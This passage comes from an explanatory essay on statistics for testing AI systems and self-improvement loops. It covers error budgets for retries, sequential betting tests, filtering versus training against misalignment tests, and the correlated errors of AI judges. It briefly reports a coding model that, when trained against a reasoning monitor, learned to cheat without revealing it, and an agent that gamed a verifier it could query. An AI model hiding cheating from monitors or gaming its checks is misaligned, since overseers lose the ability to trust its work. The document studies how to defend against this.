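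Reading the failures is often still worthwhile because they show what to fix. The developer should then move the revealed items to the selection set and replace them with new ones. But new items do not remove the risk from repeated attempts. If ten designs that each fail 1% of the time each take a new 299-run test, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes with no failures. Keeping that chance below 5% takes 528 runs per attempt, or 5,280 items for all ten.

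The developer can save most of the fresh items by running them in random order and stopping at the first failure. Items that the agent has not reached and nobody has seen are still fresh. A design that fails 1% of the time uses about 100 items on average before it fails, so nine such designs followed by one that passes use about 1,400.

### An error budget for the whole project

Dividing the risk by ten works only if the developer commits to at most ten attempts. If there is no limit on the number of attempts and the developer accepts a risk of δ for the whole project, attempt k can have a risk of δ/[k(k + 1)]. These shares of δ (a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on) never add up to more than δ. With δ at 5%, the first attempt at the 1% claim needs 368 clean runs and the tenth needs 766.

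*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies such a budget to systems that modify themselves. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The paper replaces the proof with a statistical test. If each test is valid given everything that happened before it, the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is at most δ.

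The budget works only if the records are accurate. An attempt uses up its share even if it fails or crashes halfway. The developer must therefore record each attempt before seeing any results. Otherwise, a test that starts badly could be left out of the count.

Wu and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on an image classifier. The first update raised accuracy by 11.9 points on 25,000 random draws from a pool of confirmation images, and the system accepted it. The second scored 0.43 points higher than the current model on the development images. In the confirmation test, it was right and the current model wrong 401 times, while the reverse happened 405 times, so the system rejected it. These two attempts show that the procedure can run but give little evidence about its error rate over a long project.

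In their simulations of 40 rounds, testing every change at the 5% level led to at least one mistaken acceptance in 3% to 4% of runs, and the budget cut this to about 0.2%. But nearly all the mistakes it prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect, and the budgeted runs needed more testing and ended with worse performance. In one calculation, the chance of accepting a real improvement fell from 29% at the 5% level to under 5% at the stricter level used for the tenth attempt.

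Safety tests have the same trade-off. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks has a 74% chance of completing 299 clean runs, but only a 46% chance of completing 766. A developer who has used much of the error budget on weak designs may end up rejecting a good one. This is a reason to screen candidates on the selection set first and save the fresh test for those likely to pass.

A budget also can't fix a claim that is too lenient. Wu and colleagues cite Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon (2021), who studied a problem called bio-creep in medical software updates. If each version only has to be not much worse than the one before, small losses can accumulate. Ten updates that each lose half a point add up to a loss of 5 points, even if every test result was correct. The developer can prevent this by also comparing each version with a fixed reference, such as the first approved version.

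### Tests that the developer may watch

Developers like to watch results as they come in, but in an ordinary test they can't use those results to decide whether to stop or continue. In the earlier example, if developers extend a test from 299 runs to 473 after one failure, a design with a 1% failure rate passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Each further extension raises that chance.

Tests based on betting remain valid no matter how often the developer checks the results. In one such test, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the agent fails at least 1% of the time. Each clean run multiplies the gambler's money by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure divides it by ten. If the claim is true, the bets are fair or unfavorable, so the gambler's money never averages more than $1. The chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most one in 20, since a higher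 chance would push the average above $1. This result is called Ville's inequality.

The developer can check after every run and accept the design as soon as the total reaches $20. That takes 332 clean runs, or 587 runs if one of them fails. Fixed-length tests would need only 299 and 473 runs, but the developer would have to choose in advance how many failures to allow.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applies the idea to agents that repeatedly rewrite their own prompts. Most such agents keep any change that raises the score on a small test set (greedy acceptance). PACE runs the current and proposed versions on the same items and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. For each remaining item, it multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 if only the new version is right and by 0.5 if only the old one is. It accepts the change when the money reaches $20, which requires at least eight more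 wins than losses.

The experiments used small Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, mostly on school mathematics problems. The acceptance rule used the same 40 items in every round, and a separate set of 120 items measured the true effect of each change. In one experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, so that the agent could make one large improvement by removing it. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of these brought no improvement on the separate items. PACE made only the beneficial change and used about 18% fewer evaluations.

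In another experiment, the agent's answers were partly random and no large improvement was available. Greedy acceptance still made 13 to 21 changes per run, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted less than one change per run and left accuracy almost unchanged.

A fixed-length paired test did about as well as PACE in both experiments, so most of the benefit seems to come from requiring real evidence. The freedom to stop at any time matters more for the amount of testing needed. When ZayxShawn planted a milder instruction, worth about 18 points, PACE recovered 14 of those points and greedy acceptance recovered all 18.

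The guarantee applies to each proposed change separately, so an agent that tries 100 useless changes could accept up to five of them on average. Wu and colleagues' budget can provide a guarantee for the whole run if the threshold rises with each attempt, from $40 at the first to $2,200 at the tenth. Both guarantees assume that the test items did not influence the proposed change. PACE reused its 40 items, so earlier results could influence later proposals. ZayxShawn offers experiments for that situation, but no proof.

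### Filtering designs or training against the test

How likely a passing design is to be good depends on both the test's error rate and how common good designs were to begin with. On this point, Matt MacDermott argued in 2025 that using a test for misalignment, meaning that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend, to filter finished designs is very different from training a design to pass the test.

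Suppose 10% of a developer's training methods produce an aligned system, and the test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 systems, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass, while 900 are misaligned and 90 of those also pass. So half the systems that pass are aligned.

The same calculation is easier to extend using odds. The odds of alignment start at 1 to 9. A pass multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the pass rate of aligned systems divided by the pass rate of misaligned ones. Here that ratio is 90%/10%, or 9, so the odds become 1 to 1.

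Now suppose the developer trains the system with a penalty for failing the test. In this example, MacDermott assumes that a small change to a misaligned system is enough to make it pass. Training will tend to find that change, so nearly every system will pass whether or not it is aligned. A pass then provides almost no information, and the chance of alignment stays near 10%. If the developer instead discards each system that fails and trains a new one by another randomly chosen method, a system that passes still has a 50% chance of being aligned. On average, it takes between five and six systems to get a pass.

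Passing a second, independent test with the same accuracy would multiply the odds by 9 again and raise the chance of alignment to 90%. Filtering helps little if aligned designs are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of designs are aligned and the test has a likelihood ratio of 2, a pass raises the chance of alignment to only about 2%.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) cites MacDermott's argument and agrees that tests are much more useful for evaluation if developers do not train on them. It describes an OpenAI experiment that trained a coding model against a monitor that read its written reasoning for signs of cheating. The model learned to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning. But the post tentatively favors training on some tests and keeping others for evaluation, partly because current alignment training already rewards outputs that look good to a human or AI judge.

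One reply to MacDermott is that training on a test may also produce more aligned systems. The odds that a passing system is aligned are the starting odds multiplied by the test's likelihood ratio, and training can change both. If training raised the share of aligned systems from 10% to 60% but left the test unable to distinguish them from misaligned ones, 60% of passing systems would be aligned, compared with 50% under filtering. MacDermott's conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that training mostly teaches misaligned systems to pass. This assumption is more plausible for a test that is easy to fool than for one that is hard to pass without being aligned. Filtering also requires discarding failed systems, which may be too expensive if each one takes a large training run.

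Another objection is that real developers choose their next method by looking at what failed and changing it, not at random. If a developer learns only that a design failed and switches to an unrelated method, the process is close to MacDermott's filter. Adjusting the same design after every result is closer to training against the test, even if no training algorithm uses the score.

The methods may also succeed or fail together. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy enough that 20% of methods work or so hard that none do. The average chance that a method works is still 10%, and a system that passes at the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But nine failures in a row are evidence that alignment is hard. If the tenth system then passes, its chance of being aligned is only 21%.

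Two tests can also share weaknesses. In MacDermott's example, 90 misaligned systems pass the first test, and an independent second test would catch 81 of them, leaving 9 alongside 81 aligned systems. A system that passed both tests would then have a 90% chance of being aligned. If the second test catches only 45 because it relies on similar signs to the first, that chance falls to 64%. Developers will find this overlap hard to measure because they rarely know which of the systems that passed are misaligned. One proposal is to take models with known problems, train them against one detector, and measure how much worse the other detectors become at finding the problems that remain.

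### Why retries add risk but leave the odds alone

MacDermott's 50% does not fall with more attempts, but the earlier calculations required a stricter test for each additional attempt. Both are right because their denominators differ. The table uses MacDermott's figures and assumes that the designs are independent and that the share of aligned designs is known.

| Tests each design must pass | Attempts allowed | Developer accepts an aligned design | Developer accepts a misaligned design | No design passes | Chance that an accepted design is aligned |
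|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 9% | 9% | 82% | 50% |
| One | 10 | 43% | 43% | 14% | 50% |
| Two, independent | 1 | 8% | 1% | 91% | 90% |
| Two, independent | 10 | 55% | 6% | 39% | 90% |

With one test and one attempt, the developer usually has nothing to release. Ten attempts make a release likely, which raises the risk that the project releases a misaligned system from 9% to 43%. In both cases, an accepted system has a 50% chance of being misaligned. The 43% matters to a regulator concerned about whether the project will cause harm, while a customer deciding whether to use an accepted system would look at the 50%.

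Error-rate guarantees also cover the case where none of the developer's designs are good. Ten misaligned systems would then have a 65% chance of producing at least one pass, and any system that passed would be misaligned. A developer who can't justify an estimate of how many designs are good needs that kind of guarantee, while one who can should calculate both figures.

A stricter test improves both. In the earlier example with one good design in ten, 31% of the designs that passed 299 clean runs were bad. If each design must instead pass 528 new runs, the number needed for ten attempts, 4.5% of those that pass are bad.

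Retesting the same design is different from testing a new one. If a system fails MacDermott's test and then passes an independent repeat, the failure divides the odds of alignment by 9 and the pass multiplies them by 9, so the chance of alignment returns to its original 10%. A developer who reports only the pass would claim a 50% chance of alignment.

### Hundreds of retries in self-improvement loops

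Self-improving AI systems automatically repeat the cycle of proposing and testing, often on one small set of items. Hu and Tang measured how the scores and the systems change over a whole run. In their main experiments, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters rewrote its own instructions for 20 rounds. In each round, it was given the current instruction and four mistakes, and it proposed four rewrites. Under greedy acceptance, the best rewrite replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on the selection set. Hu and Tang measured true accuracy on a separate set of 600 items.

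The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school math problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang compared selection sets of 16, 64 and 256 items, and ran each combination of model, task and acceptance rule eight times. The four mistakes came from a separate pool, so a larger selection set did not give the model more examples to learn from.

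They wrote down their hypotheses and tests in a dated plan, last changed 13 minutes before the first of 336 runs began. They wrote the analysis program ten minutes after the first run began, when 16 runs had finished, and list this among their departures from the plan. They also repeated one run after a computer ran out of memory. They used a simpler pooled test than planned, but the planned test led to the same conclusions.

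The table shows, in percentage points, how far the final selection score exceeded true accuracy under greedy acceptance, and how much accuracy improved over the starting instruction.

| Model and task | Overstatement, 16 items | Overstatement, 256 items | True gain, 16 items | True gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
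| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The larger selection set greatly reduced the overstatement everywhere, though the reduction on Banking77 narrowly missed statistical significance. It also led to better instructions on TREC. On Banking77 there was little improvement to find, and loops with 16 items raised their own scores by 12.5 points while true accuracy did not improve.

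Stricter acceptance rules did not help over whole runs. Hu and Tang tried three with 16 items:

- A conventional significance test at the 5% level rarely accepted anything, and gave up 7.4 points of true gain on TREC with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one.
- A rule that chose the best rewrite on half the items and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance on average.
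- A rule that adjusted each score using results from earlier pilot runs ended 2.1 points below it.

The last two averages are within the range that chance could explain, but neither suggests an improvement.

This is surprising, because the same kinds of rule worked better in single decisions on new items. With 16 items, a greedy decision lowered true accuracy by 0.47 points on average, while the pilot-based rule raised it by 0.28 and PACE, which accepted very little, raised it by 0.02. Hu and Tang suggest that reusing a selection set makes greedy acceptance stricter than it looks, because once a lucky instruction is accepted, later rewrites must beat its inflated score. In the second half of the runs with 16 items, that score was inflated by 13.6 points on average. Their evidence is consistent with this explanation, which they call lock-in, but does not isolate it as the cause.

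Supplying new items in every round could make a greedy loop, which accepts any apparent improvement, perform worse. In a small comparison of three runs each with 64 items, the loop accepted 33 changes with new items instead of 16, and the true gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Most rewrites after the first round were harmful, and each new set of items gave them another chance to score well by luck.

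The results differ from PACE's partly because the available gains differed in size. ZayxShawn's planted instruction lowered the agent's accuracy by more than 50 points, so removing it easily produced eight more wins than losses on 40 items. Hu and Tang's loops made smaller improvements, which seldom produce that many wins on 16 items. A strict rule is useful when the test is large enough to detect the available improvements. With a smaller test, it mostly prevents change, which a developer may still want if a harmful change would be much worse than a missed improvement.

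Selection-set scores also overstate the gains with newer models and widely used tools. Hu and Tang ran the loop with Qwen3.5-4B, starting from an instruction that was already good. They also tested two prompt optimizers, GEPA and MIPROv2. GEPA has a language model study failures and rewrite the prompt, while MIPROv2 searches a fixed list of proposed prompts. Each entry below gives the gain measured on the selection set, then the true gain, in points.

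| Method and task | 16 selection items | 256 selection items |
|---|---|---|
| Loop from a good start, TREC | 14.8 / −1.5 | 6.0 / 4.6 |
| Loop from a good start, Banking77 | 11.7 / 0.2 | 3.6 / 2.0 |
| GEPA from a simple prompt, TREC | 45.0 / 18.5 | 17.0 / 19.0 |
| GEPA from a simple prompt, Banking77 | 22.5 / 3.7 | 4.5 / 0.8 |
| GEPA from a good start, TREC | 25.0 / 1.6 | 3.0 / 0.8 |
| GEPA from a good start, Banking77 | 25.0 / 4.1 | 3.7 / 1.9 |
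| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 / 5.8 | 12.1 / 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 / −1.6 | 2.5 / 0.1 |

GEPA's true gains did not clearly increase with the size of the selection set. Each arm had the same evaluation budget, so GEPA could try about ten times as many prompts with 16 items, which may have made up for the noisier scores. MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same list at both set sizes, and the larger set doubled its true gain on TREC. Searching with a small selection set can therefore be reasonable, as long as nobody reports its scores as results. The published evaluation of GEPA used separate test sets, so these figures do not contradict it.

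The loop comparisons are less firm than the preregistered ones because Hu and Tang added four of the eight runs in each comparison after seeing the first four. They describe the combined significance tests as exploratory. All the experiments involve written instructions and automatically marked answers, so the figures may not apply to agents that write code or act over long periods.

Hu and Tang recommend a small audit for reporting progress. They scored the starting instruction and the one in place after 19 rounds on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number the loop used to score candidates with a 16-item set. Across 151 runs with 16-item sets, the loops' reported gains were too high by 10.8 points on average. The audit removed this bias and cut the typical (root-mean-square) error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7.

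An error of 5.7 points is still about as large as the average true gain of 6.2, so a single audit often can't show whether a run helped. Measuring a gain of a few points would take several hundred items. A safety claim may need even more, because a perfect score on 64 items would only show that the failure rate is below 4.6%. The audit items stay fresh only as long as the loop doesn't use them. If the developer restarts the loop because the audit was disappointing, the next run needs a new audit set or a correction for the second attempt.

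## Using a second predictor in place of experiments

Testing a frozen design can take months, and testing for some harms is itself dangerous. An alternative is to train a second predictor, keep it out of the search, and use it to score the winner. The score is weaker evidence if the two predictors make the same mistakes.

### How much of the overstatement remains

In the running example, true values and the first predictor's errors each have a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the second predictor's errors are normal, also have a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of ρ with the first predictor's errors across designs. If the first predictor overrates a design by one point, the second overrates it by ρ points on average. The search never used the second predictor, so selection can affect its error only through this correlation. The second predictor therefore overstates the winner's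 value, on average, by ρ times as much as the first does.

For the top-scoring design out of 1,000, the first predictor overstates the true value by an average of 2.3. If ρ is 0.6, about 1.4 of that overstatement remains in the second predictor's score, which averages 3.7 when the design's true value averages 2.3. The table assumes the developer requires a true value of at least 3, which only about 17% of winners have, whatever the correlation.

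| Correlation between errors | Second predictor's average overstatement | Its average score for the winner | Winners it scores at 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.3 | 28% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 49% |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 76% |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 98% |

Adding more predictors of the same kind does not reduce the average overstatement. If a hundred predictors each have errors that correlate at 0.6 with the first predictor's, their average still overstates the winner by 1.4, because averaging removes only the errors they don't share. Shared errors also make close agreement weaker evidence. If both predictors score the winner at 4.6, its expected true value rises from 2.3 to only 2.6, compared with 3.1 if their errors were independent.

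All this assumes that the second predictor scores only one design. If a developer rejects the winner after a poor second score and works down the list until a design scores well on both predictors, the second predictor has become part of the search.

### Why separate training data is not enough

Part of a predictor's error, the noise, comes from the particular examples it learned from and changes when it is trained on different ones. The rest, the bias, comes from the type of model and from gaps in data collection, so it recurs with each new training set. Two predictors built the same way from separate data share only the bias. If noise and bias each account for half the variance of the error, the correlation between the two predictors' errors is 0.5. With four times as much training data, the noise variance falls to a quarter and the correlation rises to 0.8. Both predictors are then more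 accurate, but their agreement is even less useful for detecting the error that remains.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, by Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Bryce McLaughlin, examines a common practice in which analysts fit a model to past decisions and their outcomes, choose the new decisions that the model rates highest, and report the model's prediction as the expected benefit. The paper proves that this benefit can be illusory even when the model is accurate and stable on new data, past decisions were effectively random, the type of model is flexible enough to fit the truth, and a separately trained model did the evaluation. Defenders of the practice cite these conditions as reasons to trust the prediction.

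Their simpler example has one setting, t, that runs from 0 to 1. It could be the share of refund requests that an agent handles without asking a person. The true value of a setting rises steadily from 0 at t = 0 to a peak of 1 at t = 0.9, then falls steadily back to 0 at t = 1. The analyst has unlimited, noiseless data spread evenly over all settings, and fits a straight line through the origin.

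1. The best-fitting line has a slope of (1 + 0.9)/2, or 0.95.
2. The line rises all the way, so the analyst chooses t = 1, where it predicts a value of 0.95.
3. The true value at t = 1 is 0.
4. The mean squared error over all settings is only about 0.03, and four-fifths of it comes from the last tenth of the range.

A second line fitted to separate data would be identical, so it would also predict 0.95. A better average fit doesn't help either. If the peak is at 0.99, the line explains 96% of the variation in outcomes, but it predicts 0.995 at t = 1, where the true value is still 0.

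A more flexible model would find the drop in this example. But flexible models need regularization, a penalty or limit that stops them from fitting noise, and regularization also creates bias. The second example has two towns, A and B, and almost all past refugees went to B. Each refugee has a characteristic x, averaging zero, which changes their outcome by b per unit in either town, so the choice of town doesn't affect anyone's outcome.

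In the data, x is almost identical to "x if the person went to B". Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, splits the effect, b, equally between the two. The model's predictions are right for town B, where the halves add up to b, but it predicts only half the effect in town A. For a refugee with x = −1, the true outcome is −b in both towns, but the model predicts −b/2 in A. The optimizer therefore assigns everyone with a negative x to A, for a predicted average benefit of 0.2b that does not exist. A model trained on separate data splits the effect in the same way, so it also predicts the nonexistent benefit.

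This second problem would disappear with enough data if town A kept a fixed share of arrivals, but the proof assumes that A's share shrinks as the data grows. A search over AI designs can create a similar situation by continuing to move toward kinds of design that are rare in the predictor's training data.

### A simulation with no gain to find

To see how large the effect might be in practice, Bastani and colleagues simulated a real problem, assigning refugees to American cities where they are likely to find work. They matched the refugees' characteristics and the sizes of 43 locations to published figures. A refugee's chance of employment was the average of a personal effect and a location effect. Some refugees and some locations did better than others, but no refugee was especially suited to any location. Because every location was filled, no assignment could raise the expected employment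 rate.

Bastani and colleagues trained three kinds of model on 33,000 simulated refugees, used each to assign 1,000 new ones, and repeated the assignment 250 times. The method from the original refugee study, which uses boosted decision trees, produced estimated employment gains of around 60%. The other two kinds of model produced smaller estimates, but all the gains were spurious. They warn against ranking the models by these results because the order changed in other versions of the simulation.

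They then evaluated the assignments with models trained on resampled versions of the training data. This removed most of the false gain for one kind of model, part of it for the boosted trees, and none of it for the third kind, a regularized regression. Resampled data overlaps with the original, so the simulation did not test a second predictor trained on entirely new data. The two mathematical examples prove that such a predictor can also fail, but not that this is common.

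The practice is common. Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* and found 55 papers that estimated a model, optimized a decision with it and reported the improvement. Fifty-three of them relied on a model to evaluate the result. Of these, 35 used the same model that had chosen the decision, and only four trained an evaluation model on separate data. Nine gave confidence intervals, none of which accounted for the optimization.

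The original refugee researchers have since checked their results against real outcomes. In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) used inverse probability weighting, which includes only refugees whom the agency happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them and gives more weight to those whose placement was less likely. The employment rate was 33.7%, and the model had predicted that matching would add 13.2 percentage points. The weighted estimate of the gain was 14.2 points (95% interval −0.4 to 28.8). Combining the weighting with the model's predictions gave 9.6 points (interval −4.5 to 23.6).

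Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive their original result. They suggest that their models pulled predictions toward the average and so underestimated the best matches. Most of the variants they tried show gains significantly above zero, so matching probably helps. But the intervals are so wide that the check could easily miss an overstatement of several points. The simulation doesn't contradict their conclusion, since it shows only that their original method would have reported a large gain whether or not one existed.

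### How far AI judges share their errors

Developers often use language models as predictors, for instance to read an agent's transcripts and rate how safely it behaved. Several studies have measured how much such models' errors overlap. The experiment closest to a search over designs is in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), where 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The errors of two models from different companies, measured against human ratings, had a correlation of about 0.65.

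That figure is probably somewhat too high, because when a human rating is wrong, every model that rated the résumé correctly appears to have made the same error. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that random noise in the reference measurement always looks like an error shared by all the judges.

Kim and colleagues also studied multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had guessed at random. Two models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Accuracy mattered more. Better models tended to make the same mistakes even when their makers and designs differed. A developer who replaces a weak second predictor with a strong one may therefore get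 smaller errors that overlap more with the first predictor's.

More recent papers report similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were often confident in the wrong answers they shared, although the comparison covered only 46 questions.

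*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculated how many independent judges a panel of AI models is equivalent to. Nine models from seven companies labeled 1,000 pairs of sentences, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula for the effective sample size of correlated test runs, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding similar models could never raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

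A panel is still useful for choosing. In the running example, suppose the developer ranks the 1,000 designs by the average score of nine predictors with Kohli's correlation. The winner's average true value rises from 2.3 to 2.7 and the overstatement falls from 2.3 to 1.2. With nine independent predictors, the overstatement would be 0.3. (Kohli measured correlation across test items, and the figure for whole designs could differ. Errors specific to one item average out over a long test, but a judge's leniency toward one style of agent does not.)

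Afrin and Shihab found a similar pattern in real selections. They had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 math problems. Compared with a single judge, the panel reduced the overstatement and chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was clearly better than the plain average. The small model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so these results may not apply to stronger models.

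### What changing the predictor achieves

New training data may leave much of the bias in place. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) studied reward models, which developers make by training a language model further on human preferences. Reward models built from Meta's Llama differed in their value biases from those built from Google's Gemma. Changing the source of the preference data had little effect on this gap, and reducing it took roughly 100,000 or more preference pairs. The study compared only Llama and Gemma as starting models.

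A developer who wants a less correlated second predictor should change the preference data as well as the starting language model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined four reward models trained on one preference dataset and found that they relied too heavily on superficial patterns in it.

It also helps to measure the overlap for the specific pair of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) did this for four pairs on a set of difficult science questions. Of the questions that at least one model got wrong, the share on which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2% to 47% across the pairs. A low share can mean that one model is much more accurate than the other, but the range shows how misleading an average correlation could be for any one pair.

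Sometimes a second predictor does confirm a gain. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) improved a research agent's prompt using one company's models as judges, then had Claude Opus 4.8 score the result. The gain was 0.129 by Claude's scores and 0.069 by the original judges', so favoritism within one company's models does not explain it. A person had labeled 48 citations, and Claude agreed with those labels at least as well as the original judge did. This human check makes the second score credible, although the comparison of gains covered only 12 tasks.

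Without an outside measurement, no analysis of the scores can reveal an error that all the predictors share. Afrin and Shihab prove this. Suppose every predictor overrates agents that write confidently by one point. The scores would be the same if confident agents really were one point better and the predictors were right. Disagreement between predictors shows how much their errors differ, but even large disagreement doesn't reveal the error they share.

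### Predictors under search

*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) offers a direct comparison between predictions and more computationally intensive tests in aircraft design. Optimizers and AI agents searched for efficient wings with 38 adjustable dimensions. A surrogate, which is a learned predictor of performance, took about a second to score a wing. A full airflow simulation averaged about 30 processor-core hours and often failed to produce a result. Each search could use up to 4,096 surrogate scores and 32 simulations.

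One method ranked its wing designs by surrogate score alone and sent the top 32 to the simulator. Another used the same optimizer but used each simulation result to help choose the next wings to propose. The table shows how many of ten searches ended with a wing that the simulator could evaluate.

| Lift the wing must provide | Ranked by surrogate alone | Simulation results guide new proposals |
|---|---|---|
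| Low | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Medium | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| High | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

A third method used simulation results to reorder a fixed list of designs, and did no better than the surrogate alone. When the wings the surrogate scored highest got through the simulator, they were slightly more efficient than the wings found with feedback. The surrogate's main weakness was that it had learned only from successful simulations and gave high scores to wings that would fail. Some of these failures came from the simulator's settings rather than the wing. With a different setting, about 600 of 1,913 wings passed a preparation step that they had previously failed.

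Yang and colleagues also trained separate predictors to identify wings that would fail. On the original data, these predictors had a 65% to 71% chance of ranking a random failing wing as riskier than a random successful one, compared with 50% for guessing. On wings proposed by the optimizers, this chance ranged from 41% to 75%, and for low-lift wings it was no better than guessing. A second predictor that works on ordinary designs may therefore be much less useful on designs selected by a search.

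Some of the AI agents built extra predictors during their searches. In one case, the new predictor's estimates were about 12% too high, while the original surrogate's were within 0.5%. In another, the extra predictors were too pessimistic and led the agent to delay testing a good family of wings. These are only two cases, but they show why a disagreement between two predictors isn't enough to tell which one to trust.

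A search will not always exploit a predictor's weakness. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, studied an agent that designs machine-learning programs and explains its choices. If the agent claims that an input is important, their verifier removes that input, retrains the program and checks whether performance drops. The verifier's score is an average over claims, so the agent could raise it by making only a few safe claims.

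In the original system, the verifier's contribution to the search score was less than 9% of that from normal variation in accuracy, too little to reveal whether the search would exploit the verifier. Lee and colleagues then raised the verifier's weight until its contribution was over 40 times that variation on two of the six datasets. The agent still did not make fewer claims. When they explained the scoring rule to the agent and told it to make fewer claims, it made 18% to 35% fewer on four datasets.

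The agent could therefore game the verifier, but the search did not find a way to do so. Lee and colleagues attribute this largely to the setup, in which the feedback never mentioned the number of claims and each search made at most 38 proposals. A longer search with more detailed feedback might behave differently.

The results were less reassuring when the agent could query the verifier before submitting a design. On a credit-scoring dataset, the share of its claims that passed rose from 40% to 50%, while the quality of its explanations on unseen data fell by about half. A scoring rule that penalized smaller programs may explain part of that fall, and the experiments used only one language model and three runs per condition. Even so, the result is a good reason to hide a second predictor's scores from whoever proposes the designs.

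### Correcting a predictor with experiments

Prediction-powered inference can remove a predictor's bias by using real experiments on the frozen design, even if nobody knows where the bias came from. For the refund agent, suppose an AI grader can read any transcript cheaply, while an accountant finds the real outcome by tracing the payments.

1. The agent handles N randomly chosen tasks, and the developer averages the grader's scores.
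2. It handles another n random tasks, which both the grader and the accountant mark.
3. The developer averages the accountant's result minus the grader's score over those n tasks, and adds this correction to the first average.

If the grader is eight points too generous to this design, the first average is eight points too high and the correction is minus eight on average, so the bias cancels. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance of the result as

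σ_f²/N + σ_e²/n,

where σ_f is the standard deviation of the grader's scores and σ_e is that of the difference between real outcome and score.

Suppose the grader gives an average score of 88% on 10,000 tasks. It averages 87% on 400 further tasks, and the accountant finds that the agent succeeded on 79% of those. The corrected estimate is 88 + (79 − 87) = 80%. If the real outcomes have a standard deviation of 40 points, and σ_f and σ_e are both 28.3, the standard error is √(800/10,000 + 800/400) = 1.44 points.

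| Evidence | Estimate | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone, 10,000 tasks | 88% | 87.5% |
| Accountant alone, 400 tasks | 79% | 75.7% |
| Grader corrected by accountant | 80% | 77.6% |

The bound based on the grader's scores alone is precise but wrong, because grading many tasks reduces the noise, not the grader's systematic error. Without the grader, the accountant would need to check about 770 tasks to match the precision of the corrected estimate, so using the grader saves about 370 checks.

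The experiments must test the winning design. Results from other designs can correct only the predictor's average error across designs, which is already zero in the running example. They don't correct the unusually large error that helped this design win. The developer should also choose the tasks at random and settle on the grader before seeing the accountant's results.

Doubly robust estimation, the combined method that Bansak and colleagues used, applies the same correction when some cases are more likely than others to be measured. It divides the difference between each measured outcome and its prediction by the probability that the case was measured. The estimate is reliable in large samples if either those probabilities or the predictions are right. Bansak and colleagues had to rely on past placements, few of which matched the algorithm's choices. A developer who can run the frozen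 design has an easier task because they can decide which cases to measure and know the probabilities exactly.

### When the correction saves experiments

The number of experiments saved depends on how well the predictor distinguishes tasks where this design succeeds from tasks where it fails. Chen and colleagues show that, with plenty of predictions, the number of experiments needed falls by a fraction of about R², the square of the correlation between prediction and outcome. A correlation of 0.9 saves 81% of the experiments, 0.7 saves about half and 0.3 saves only 9%. A constant bias in the predictions doesn't reduce the saving, because the correction removes it.

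The developer needs the correlation for the winner's own tasks, which may be lower than the correlation for ordinary designs. A search that favors high scores can pick a design that the predictor rates highly on almost every task. If the scores hardly vary, they contain little information about which tasks the design fails.

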